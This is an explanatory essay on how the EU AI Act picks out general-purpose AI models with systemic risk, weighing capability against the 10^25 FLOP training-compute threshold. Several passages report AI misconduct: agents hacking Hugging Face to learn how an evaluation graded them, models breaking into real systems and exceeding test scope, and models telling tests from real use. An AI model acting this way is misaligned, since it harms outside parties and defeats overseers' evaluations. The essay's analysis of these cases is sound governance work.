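# Capability or training compute: how to decide which AI models pose systemic risk

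## What does the AI Act say about where systemic risk comes from?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages up to 2028. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants, and the strictness of those rules depends largely on what the product is for. One chapter concerns general-purpose AI models, the large models on which other companies build their products, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and the models of the French company Mistral. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no such chapter; the Council and the European Parliament added it later. Tristan Marcelin, of the Parliament's research service, writes in *AI Act* (2025) that the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose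 models "according to their capabilities".

The chapter sets two tiers of duties. Every provider, meaning a company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model has "systemic risk", artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* also requires the provider to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks it may create in the EU. The provider must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and secure the model and its hardware against attack.

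The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that an open-source licence exempts providers of ordinary models from some of the paperwork but gives no exemption to providers of models in the upper tier. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers who ignore them. Much therefore depends on which models are in the upper tier. The legislators defined that tier by what a model can do, and they set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in for that definition.

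### The definitions

Point 63 of *Article 3*, published online by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can integrate into many products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are a non-binding account of how it will apply the Act's chapter on these models. Under the guidelines, a model that can only play chess or transcribe speech is too narrow to meet the definition, even after heavy training.

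Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in floating-point format, which computers usually use to represent real numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations across all the activities that build up a model's capabilities before release. The threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, an earlier set of questions and answers from the European Commission, put the cost of a training run on that scale at tens of millions of euros, based on an estimate by the research group Epoch AI.

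Point 64 of the Act's definitions says a model has high-impact capabilities if they "match or exceed" the recorded abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Point 65 sets three conditions for systemic risk. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach (how widely people and businesses use them) or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, through the many products and companies that depend on the model.

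Neither definition mentions compute. Systemic risk is defined by reference to high-impact capabilities, which are defined by what the best models can do at the time. A model that a billion people used for simple chores would have enormous reach, but under the wording of point 65 that reach only matters if the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.

### Article 51, step by step

Article 51 sets out two ways to classify a model as posing systemic risk. Under paragraph 1(a) of the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks on which developers score and compare models. Under paragraph 1(b), the Commission can designate a model if it finds capabilities or an impact equivalent to those in 1(a). It can act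 on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, and its decision is guided by criteria in Annex XIII, including the number of users.

Compute first appears in paragraph 2, under which a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities". This presumption is a rule about evidence, so the Commission does not have to prove that the model is among the best, and the provider may argue that it is not. Under paragraph 3, the Commission must adjust the thresholds and add to the benchmarks and indicators when technical progress makes that necessary.

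Three hypothetical models show how these rules work together. The first was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP but turned out mediocre. It starts in the upper tier, though its provider can try to show that it doesn't belong there. The second used 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the compute threshold, and is as capable as the best models in the world. On the wording of paragraph 1(a), it already has systemic-risk status, since capability is the criterion. But the presumption doesn't apply to it, and according to the European Commission its provider has no duty to notify, because only the compute threshold and a related rule for modified models currently trigger notification. In practice, the Commission would have to notice the model and designate it. The third model is well short of the best, but half the companies in Europe depend on it. It too can be covered only by designation. The Commission has acknowledged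 that such models can also pose systemic risks, through their reach or through the tools and software that others build around them.

All this is still the law. The European Parliament and Council amended the AI Act in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They narrowed the definition of a "safety component" and added definitions of company sizes, but the AI Act Service Desk's text, current to 27 July 2026, shows no change to Article 51.

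The reasons for the design are in the recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law and guide its interpretation but are not binding. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 110*, systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach". It also lists other influences, such as how autonomously the model works, which tools it can use, how its provider releases it and whether users can remove its safeguards. Several of its example harms plainly require a powerful model: help with designing chemical or biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and models that copy themselves. Others, such as discriminatory content and disinformation, do not obviously require one.

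The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* states that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". It describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", given the state of the art when the Act entered into force. The figure of 10^25 is an "initial threshold", which the Commission should adjust for better algorithms and hardware and supplement with benchmarks and indicators of capability. Every such measure, including compute, should be a strong predictor of a model's generality, its capabilities and the systemic risk that comes with them.

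Recital 111 gives reach a larger role than Article 51 does. Under the recital, a model can be classified as posing systemic risk either for its high-impact capabilities or for a significant impact on the market "due to its reach". Under Article 51, reach matters only when the Commission decides whether to designate a model.

The AI Act's criterion is capability, but it also uses compute, partly because compute can be known earlier. According to recital 111, the full range of a model's capabilities may become clear only after release. A provider allocates compute before training starts, so it can know early that a model will cross the compute threshold. This convenience has also affected the terminology. In its FAQ, the European Commission calls the capability route of Article 51 the "compute threshold condition", naming it after the approximation rather than after capability itself.

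### A moving bar and a fixed number

Whether a model has high-impact capabilities depends on how it compares with the best models of its day. In its guidelines, the European Commission says it expects the level to change over time and "does not consider it to refer to a fixed level of capabilities". The training compute threshold in Article 51(2), by contrast, stays at 10^25 floating-point operations until the Commission changes it, whatever the best models can do.

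As the technology improves, the group of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP overlaps less with the group that has high-impact capabilities. A model above the threshold stays there even after newer models surpass it, so the presumption covers more and more models that are far behind the best. Meanwhile, better training methods give developers more capability for each operation, so a model below the threshold may match older models that took far more compute. Whether it has high-impact capabilities depends on how much the best models have improved in the meantime. If they have improved faster still, it does not, even though it can do everything that made the older models worrying.

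In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), the legal scholars Philipp Hacker and Lilian Edwards and the AI researcher Atoosa Kasirzadeh object to this as a "moving target problem": older models lose their systemic-risk status when new ones appear, although neither the risks nor the uses of the older models have changed. They add that when progress stalls and many models have similar capabilities, it becomes unclear which are the "most advanced". Both objections are reasonable, but the fixed compute threshold weakens the first. A model above 10^25 FLOP is still presumed to pose systemic risk when a better one appears, because its training compute never falls. And when a provider contests the presumption, the Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification.

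There is still a case for a relative bar. In its questions and answers, the European Commission argued that the most advanced models may bring novel risks because they push the state of the art, and that the set of regulated models may change with "potential societal adaptation to increasingly advanced models". The Commission seems to think that a capability is most dangerous while it is new, and that defences catch up. This is plausible for software flaws, which defenders can find and patch with the same tools. It is less plausible for help with making a pathogen, since the release of a better model this year does not make last year's model less dangerous.

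The definition also doesn't settle how close to the best a model must come. On a strict reading, "match or exceed" might cover only two or three models in the world. The European Commission takes the phrase to mean being "amongst" the most advanced models, which covers more of them, but it doesn't specify a margin, ranking or score. It says it will consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold, as well as other evidence of capability, including benchmark results that the provider has achieved or forecast.

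### An "imperfect proxy"

In April 2025 the AI Office opened a consultation on how to apply the chapter. In its working document, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), the office called training compute an "imperfect proxy" for how general and capable a model is, but considered it the measure that offered the most legal certainty at the time.

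The admission concerned a different threshold from the one at 10^25 FLOP. The AI Office was deciding which models count as general-purpose at all, and it proposed to presume that a text- or image-generating model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^22 FLOP. It wrote that benchmarks were "still too immature" to support reliable criteria for that purpose, and the many firms that have to check whether the chapter applies to them need a measure that is easy to calculate. Compute also combines two quantities in one number, because it is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) multiplied by the number of training examples.

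In its final guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission still called compute an "imperfect proxy" but kept using it to identify general-purpose models, now describing it as "the most suitable approach at present". It raised the threshold for these models to 10^23 FLOP because it had concluded that the reference models below that figure were research projects by universities and non-profits and did not represent what the Act should cover. The Commission also dropped its remark about immature benchmarks and added a footnote saying it may use benchmarks for this purpose in the future. For the 10^25 FLOP threshold, which guidelines cannot change, it followed recital 111 and described compute as a "relevant metric" for identifying high-impact capabilities, without repeating that it is imperfect.

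Training compute is an imperfect proxy at 10^23 FLOP, and it would be odd if it were sound at 10^25, where the task is if anything harder. The higher threshold has to separate the most capable models from those that are nearly as capable, whereas the lower one only has to separate models that can do many things from models that cannot.

In Out-Law News' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI*, Wouter Seinen, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, called "imperfect proxy" an understatement and said it was unclear how the computing power behind a model indicates its importance or level of risk. His doubt extends to risk, while the AI Office's concession was only about capability. The 10^25 threshold depends on compute indicating capability and on capability indicating risk, and either assumption could be wrong even if the other is right.

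### Are high-impact capabilities enough?

On its face, Article 51 suggests that a model plainly among the most capable in the world belongs in the systemic-risk category, whether or not it also poses a systemic risk as defined in Article 3(65). A model need only meet "any of the following conditions", and the condition in paragraph 1(a) concerns only capability. The European Commission also reads the article this way, treating a model as having systemic-risk status from the moment it meets either condition.

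Hacker and colleagues disagree, arguing that paragraph 1(a) by itself would cover every leading model, even one that posed no systemic risk because, say, it had near-perfect guardrails. The Act defines systemic risk separately and attaches conditions to it, so they conclude that a model must both have high-impact capabilities and present a risk that is significant, specific to those capabilities and able to spread at scale.

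Other parts of the law offer support for both views. Recital 111 supports the Commission's, because under it a model "should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities". Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, the law firm's copy of the next recital, also supports the Commission, because the presumption there goes directly from the threshold to systemic risk. But Article 52(2) lets a provider argue that a model over the threshold exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. This wording leaves room for a highly capable model without systemic risk, and the Commission accepts in its guidelines that such models may exist.

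The practical difference is mostly in who has to prove what. On the Commission's reading, a model's capabilities place it in the systemic-risk tier, and the provider must argue that it doesn't belong there. The guardrails in Hacker and colleagues' example would not support that argument, because the Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as a ground for leaving the tier. It holds that the model "still poses systemic risks" which the provider must go on managing. The Commission has the better argument here. Article 55 exists to make providers build and maintain safeguards, and a provider who could escape it by having them would then be free to let them lapse. The remaining dispute is over a narrow class of models, the most advanced ones that are harmless for some reason other than their safeguards, and the Commission gives no example of one. Only the Court of Justice of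 the EU can settle the matter authoritatively.

More depends on how the word "specific" is read. If a systemic risk must belong to a category that arises only with the best models, almost nothing qualifies, because older models can also assist with cyberattacks or disinformation. If the best models need only have the capability behind the risk, even when weaker ones have it too, the definition also covers false statements and discrimination at scale. Hacker and colleagues would like a more open definition but think the law supports a reading between these two, in which a risk is specific if its level (probability combined with severity) is significantly higher in the most advanced models. Under this reading, if an old model offers some help with a biological weapon but a new one gives an attacker far more, the risk is systemic. This fits recital 110, where risk grows with capability.

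The drawback of that reading is that a risk of about the same size in old and new models is not systemic, however large it is. Hacker and colleagues consider this a conceptual error in the Act. They point to image models far from the frontier that are used for "nudification", the making of fake nude pictures of real people. The harm is real, but that does not mean the remedy belongs in this chapter. In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council added nudification to the Act's prohibited practices. That ban covers an AI system no matter how advanced its model is.

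They propose separating two questions that the Act treats as one: what a systemic risk is, and which models should carry the duties of Article 55. Lawmakers could then accept that many models can create systemic risk and still place the duties on only some of them, whether to spare small firms, to have a clear rule or to focus enforcement on the most likely sources of harm. They could select those models by training compute, a minimum benchmark score, release date or company size. The current Act allows less choice, because although the Commission may give some weight to the number of users under recital 111, its measure of high-impact capabilities has to track what models can do.

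## Why would risk follow what a model can do?

Tying the Commission's measure to capability makes sense only if risk depends on capability. The recitals assert that it does, but the legislators left the reasoning unstated. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model can contribute to large-scale harm only if it can perform a harmful task itself or enable a person to perform it.
2. More capable models can perform more of these tasks.
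3. Training compute affects harm only through the abilities it produces.
4. Therefore the harm that a model could cause grows with its capabilities, and compute matters only as a sign of them.

The conclusion is about the harm a model *could* cause, which is weaker than a conclusion about risk, because risk also depends on how likely the harm is. A model that could help someone build a weapon may never do so, because its safeguards hold or because nobody who wants one gets access to the model. Even if all three premises are true, capability sets only an upper limit on risk.

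The easiest premise to accept is that training compute adds no risk of its own. If two models have the same abilities, but one took ten times as much compute because its developer trained it inefficiently, the extra compute doesn't make that model more useful to a terrorist. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk and training compute a "very imperfect" one, because compute is a proxy for capability and so is less directly related to harm.

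Computing power matters in its own right once a model is in use, because it limits how many copies can work at the same time. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe how hundreds of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. But the threshold in Article 51 does not count the computing power used to run a model.

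More capable models can do more harmful things on average, but there are exceptions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as "jagged" because leading systems answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science yet struggle to count the objects in a picture. METR (2026), a research group that tests advanced AI models, found the same unevenness in Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve but sometimes misread nuanced instructions. Ranking models by general capability will therefore misjudge the risk of some, since one model can beat another overall and still be worse at a particular dangerous task. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) points out that small specialised tools can also do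 significant harm.

### Three routes from ability to harm

The premise that harm requires ability is strongest for malicious use. Many abilities are dual-use. As Koessler and colleagues note, a model that helps scientists develop new medicines might also help terrorists develop new toxins. A model that can't do chemistry can't help with either. Developers already act on this reasoning, even without an attack to point to. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because the companies' tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

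The risk from a model depends on how much it adds to what an attacker could do without it. Raman and colleagues therefore recommend comparing that risk with a suitable base case, such as what the attacker could already achieve with existing tools. Saving an expert an afternoon helps an attacker less than letting a beginner do an expert's work. Underground marketplaces already sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill a cyberattack requires, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for Bengio and colleagues' work.

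Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and people cannot reliably stop it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the group assess this risk from the agents they use internally. METR sorted its findings into "means" (what harmful actions the agents could take), "motive" (why they might try) and "opportunity" (whether they would get the chance). An agent with a motive and an opportunity can do little damage without the means, which is its capability, so this risk also depends on what a model can do.

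The link between capability and risk is much weaker when the harm is a flaw that spreads from one model into many products. If a model marks down job applicants from a particular group, every recruitment program built on it may do the same. The model needs only enough ability for companies to adopt it, and the harm comes from something it does badly. Higher capability can raise or lower this risk, since a better model may make fewer mistakes but more companies may rely on it.

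Raman and colleagues' draft of November 2024 covered only capability-based categories of malicious use. They widened it after workshops and new drafts of EU guidance, because they had concluded that the most probable "insidious" risks come from the cumulative effect of AI systems in critical domains. They think sorting risks by capability leaves out harms such as large-scale discrimination and the decline of democratic norms.

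### METR's review of Anthropic's models

The best recent evidence on how capability relates to risk comes from an outside check on one developer, Anthropic. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, assesses the dangers of its own models. Its chapter on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, considers ability, tendency and safeguards: the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, severe misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice is unlikely to pervade their behaviour, and safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. Anthropic rated the risk "low". Its previous rating was "very low", according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

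Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that chapter for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. They agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on its alignment training, which is meant to make models pursue the intended aims. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

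Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic requested minor changes to the wording and method, but the reviewers say that it redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change.

The verdict supports the claim that large-scale harm requires ability. METR had doubts about Anthropic's monitoring and how well it could detect bad tendencies, but still judged the risk low because models that cannot carry out a catastrophe are unlikely to cause one. The verdict does not show that every capable model is dangerous, or that the most advanced models of the day always pose a catastrophic risk. Anthropic's models are among the most advanced and so have high-impact capabilities under the AI Act, yet METR judged this particular risk from them to be low.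 The Act defines those capabilities relative to the most advanced models, whereas METR assessed whether the models could carry out a catastrophe at all. Systemic risk under the Act also covers more than misalignment, so a low rating from METR would not take a model out of the upper tier.

Reassurance based on a model's limited ability also goes out of date quickly. In June 2026 METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. One limitation Anthropic lists for its own argument is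 that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), separates capability from risk more sharply. It concerns the danger that AI systems take over AI research and speed it up. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger. This is a good argument for a capability trigger in law, which can bring a model under supervision while the risk is still low.

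### What capability leaves out

A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, provides the clearest evidence that a model's abilities and tendencies are different things. The institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The same model did all 43 runs, so nobody could have predicted from its score on a capability test which runs would go wrong, or how many.

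Circumstances mattered as well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. One case involved an early version of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, in January 2026.

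Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the other three cases and the incident in the UK institute's test to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Neither explanation is about the models' ability, but a model too weak to break into anything would have done no damage under the same conditions.

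Kapoor and Narayanan think risk depends mostly on what companies and defenders do. They argue that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and that investing more in controlling agents is likely to achieve more than investing more in alignment. They would rather identify specific dangers, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and build defences against each, and they reject the idea that an agent beyond its developer's control is inherently catastrophic. The harm from a model's hacking ability depends partly on whether it helps attackers more than it helps the people who repair security flaws. On this view, the same model could be more dangerous in one year than in another.

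Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, which supports their emphasis on safeguards. They admit, too, that they underestimated how quickly capabilities could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. This supports watching capabilities closely, because defences designed for last year's models may not work against this year's.

Risk also depends on how a developer releases a model. Koessler and colleagues point out that a dangerous ability may not lead to harm if malicious people cannot access the model or if society strengthens its defences. The number of such people, their skill and their willingness to act also affect the risk, and none of these is a property of the model.

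The *International AI Safety Report*, which over 100 experts helped to prepare under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, takes a similar position. The 2026 edition, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk". Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Capability assessments are therefore an incomplete measure of risk and sometimes miss capabilities too.

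The 2026 edition covers only risks that arise "at the frontier of AI capabilities", while the 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope to focus on an area of high uncertainty and to complement other work, including that of a United Nations panel. The narrower scope is therefore not evidence that less capable models are harmless.

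These objections show that capability is a poor measure of total risk. They count less against using capability to decide which models to supervise, because a provider can weaken its safeguards or release a model more widely after the model is classified. The strongest of these objections to the Act's design is that wide use can spread a model's flaws, and a capability test may never identify the models responsible.

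### Measuring risk directly

If capability is only a proxy for risk, regulators could try to measure the risk itself. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a regulator or company will accept. Other industries have long used them. Koessler and colleagues cite US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. In many industries, companies whose risk falls between two such limits must keep reducing it until the cost of further reductions is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

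In the simplest version, the level of risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. Suppose an attack would kill 100,000 people, and a model raises its yearly probability by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. The model then adds 100,000 × 0.0001 = 10 expected deaths a year. When regulators set limits on deaths, they more often set a maximum frequency for each of several death tolls, with lower frequencies for accidents that kill more people.

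Risk thresholds address what society cares about. They can also express different dangers in the same units, so that a company doesn't spend heavily on a small risk while neglecting a large one. A limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable.

The probability is hard to estimate. Aviation regulators can draw on a long record of flights and failures, but there is no comparable record of catastrophes caused by AI. Raman and colleagues write that estimates for rare or novel disasters depend on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad plausible range instead of a clear line. In the example above, if experts could say only that the probability would rise by between 0.0001 and 1 percentage point, the expected harm would be anywhere from 0.1 to 1,000 deaths a year, so they could not tell whether it exceeded a limit of ten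 deaths.

Loss of control is even harder to estimate. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. Cotra thinks it is difficult to put a confident upper limit on the risk, even for a period of months.

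Companies would also have a motive to produce low estimates if a high one could stop a release. Deciding how much harm to accept in return for the benefits of a general-purpose technology is a political judgement. Developers have made little progress in quantifying risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's safety policy a score of 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance as a quantified severity multiplied by a quantified probability. The policy counts a harm as severe if it kills or injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but it gives no probabilities for specific risks.

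Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds. A regulator or company would first choose an acceptable level of risk. It would then map the steps from an ability to a harm, for example from instructions for making a pathogen to its release, and set the threshold at the capability level where the risk would exceed that limit. Koessler and colleagues find that companies tend to ask whether an ability could lead to disaster without asking how likely that is, which can make the thresholds too strict.

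Their scheme uses compute as an early filter for models that deserve a closer look, and capability as the main trigger for further safety measures. Risk estimates inform both the thresholds and individual decisions, and should gain weight if they become more reliable. They praise the AI Act for using compute mainly as a filter. But crossing the Act's threshold also triggers the duties of Article 55 by default, so errors in the compute measure have legal consequences before anyone has assessed what the model can do.

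## How well does training compute stand in for capability?

How often the compute measure goes wrong depends on how closely a model's abilities follow the computation that went into it. The case that they do rests on scaling laws, which are regularities in how AI models improve as developers train them on a larger scale. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. When a developer spends more compute, on a bigger model and more text, the loss falls along a smooth curve that is roughly a power law:

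loss ≈ a × C^(−b)

Here C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from existing models. If b is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, and another factor of ten cuts it by the same proportion. Each reduction takes far more compute than the last, but a developer can train a few small models, fit a curve to their losses and estimate the loss of a model 100 times larger.

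*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) cites Epoch AI data on 231 language models, in which larger training runs were associated with lower loss. Outside experts wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. One of them, Jaime Sevilla, also writes for Epoch AI.

A lower loss does not guarantee any particular ability. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) points out that scaling laws reliably predict only the loss. Code generation has improved predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have improved erratically. Many scaling laws are also based on fewer than 100 models. Erben and colleagues largely agree, finding that compute helps predict a model's average performance across many tasks but is unreliable for any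 single task. Compute is therefore better suited to identifying high-impact capabilities, which the AI Act defines in terms of overall ability, than to finding one dangerous skill.

Epoch AI estimated models' training compute from their benchmark scores. For models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, but the true figure was about 7.9 × 10^24, which is below the legal threshold. Epoch AI also made the task easier by excluding reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the least efficient older models. Compute can therefore indicate which of two models is more capable when their compute differs a hundredfold, but it is little help when both are near the threshold.

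### What compute offers a regulator

Erben and colleagues claim that training compute has four advantages: it tracks capability, the provider knows it before release, outsiders can check it, and it tracks cost.

Training compute is available earlier than any other measure. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer can be confident, one to three weeks before the main training run begins, that its model will cross the threshold. They concede that this early notice is of limited use for assessing risk, because the model does not exist yet and cannot be tested.

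A regulator could compare a developer's records with those of cloud companies, which know how many chips a customer used and for how long. In practice, this is difficult because about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and a developer with something to hide could split a training run among several cloud companies. The public has even less information. Epoch AI lists 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and it rates only nine of the estimates as high-precision.

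The link between compute and cost has more to do with fairness than with accuracy. Large training runs are expensive, so a compute threshold mostly exempts universities and small companies.

### Two ways to count

A developer can count operations from its hardware:

compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve. Erben and colleagues put it at 20 to 60 percent for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. If utilisation was 40 percent, the cluster performed about 6.6 × 10^18 operations per second and would have needed 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

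The alternative is to count from the model. To process one token, a model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, at a cost of about four more. This gives six operations per parameter per token:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25. The table also includes estimates for two Chinese models, calculated with the same formula from their developers' published sizes.

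| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Relative to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.8 times |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.7 billion | 18 trillion | 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.79 times |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.33 times |

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its parameters to process each token. Of its 671 billion parameters, only 37 billion are active for a given token, so the formula should count only those. Counting all 671 billion would give about 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and well above the threshold.

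Both methods are approximate. Erben and colleagues report a more detailed calculation for Llama 3.1 405B that gives 4.06 × 10^25, less than 7 percent above the result of the simple formula. But when they compared hardware and parameter estimates for 23 models, the two differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Llama is so far over the threshold that a difference of this size doesn't affect its classification. It could put Qwen2.5-72B over the threshold, since a hardware estimate 1.4 times higher than the parameter estimate would be 1.1 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both figures and use their geometric mean, the square root of their product. In the Qwen example, the mean is 9.3 × 10^24, just under the threshold.

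Developers also have to know which operations to count. Erben and colleagues would include those that directly shape the released model's parameters and leave out abandoned experiments. That omits a lot of computation. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* summarises media reports that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments, rather than for training runs or serving customers.

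### More ability from each operation

Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less training compute. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. This is a best guess from poor data, because developers often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks rarely stay useful for long enough to show a trend.

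Other estimates differ widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three, all of which imply that the compute requirement halves every six to eight months, or falls roughly three- to fourfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bases its much higher estimate only on the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far. It therefore measures how little compute a developer needs to match what others have already done, which matters most for models just under a legal threshold.

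Suppose a model needed exactly 10^25 FLOP in August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force. At Ho's central rate, a developer could match it two years later with 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission begins to treat a model as general-purpose. At the fastest rate in Ho's range, the developer would need 4 × 10^21 FLOP, and at the slowest, 2.5 × 10^24, which is still well below the threshold.

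Ho thinks much of the gain comes from better data. Distillation, for example, trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities and took only 3 percent of the compute. A count of the student's training compute leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

Some gains work against this pattern because they grow with scale. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, is more efficient than its predecessor, and in one set of experiments that Ho describes, its advantage grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If most improvements behave like this, the developers with the largest budgets gain the most, and a ranking by compute stays closer to a ranking by ability. The experiments were tiny by current standards, so it is uncertain whether the trend holds near 10^25 FLOP.

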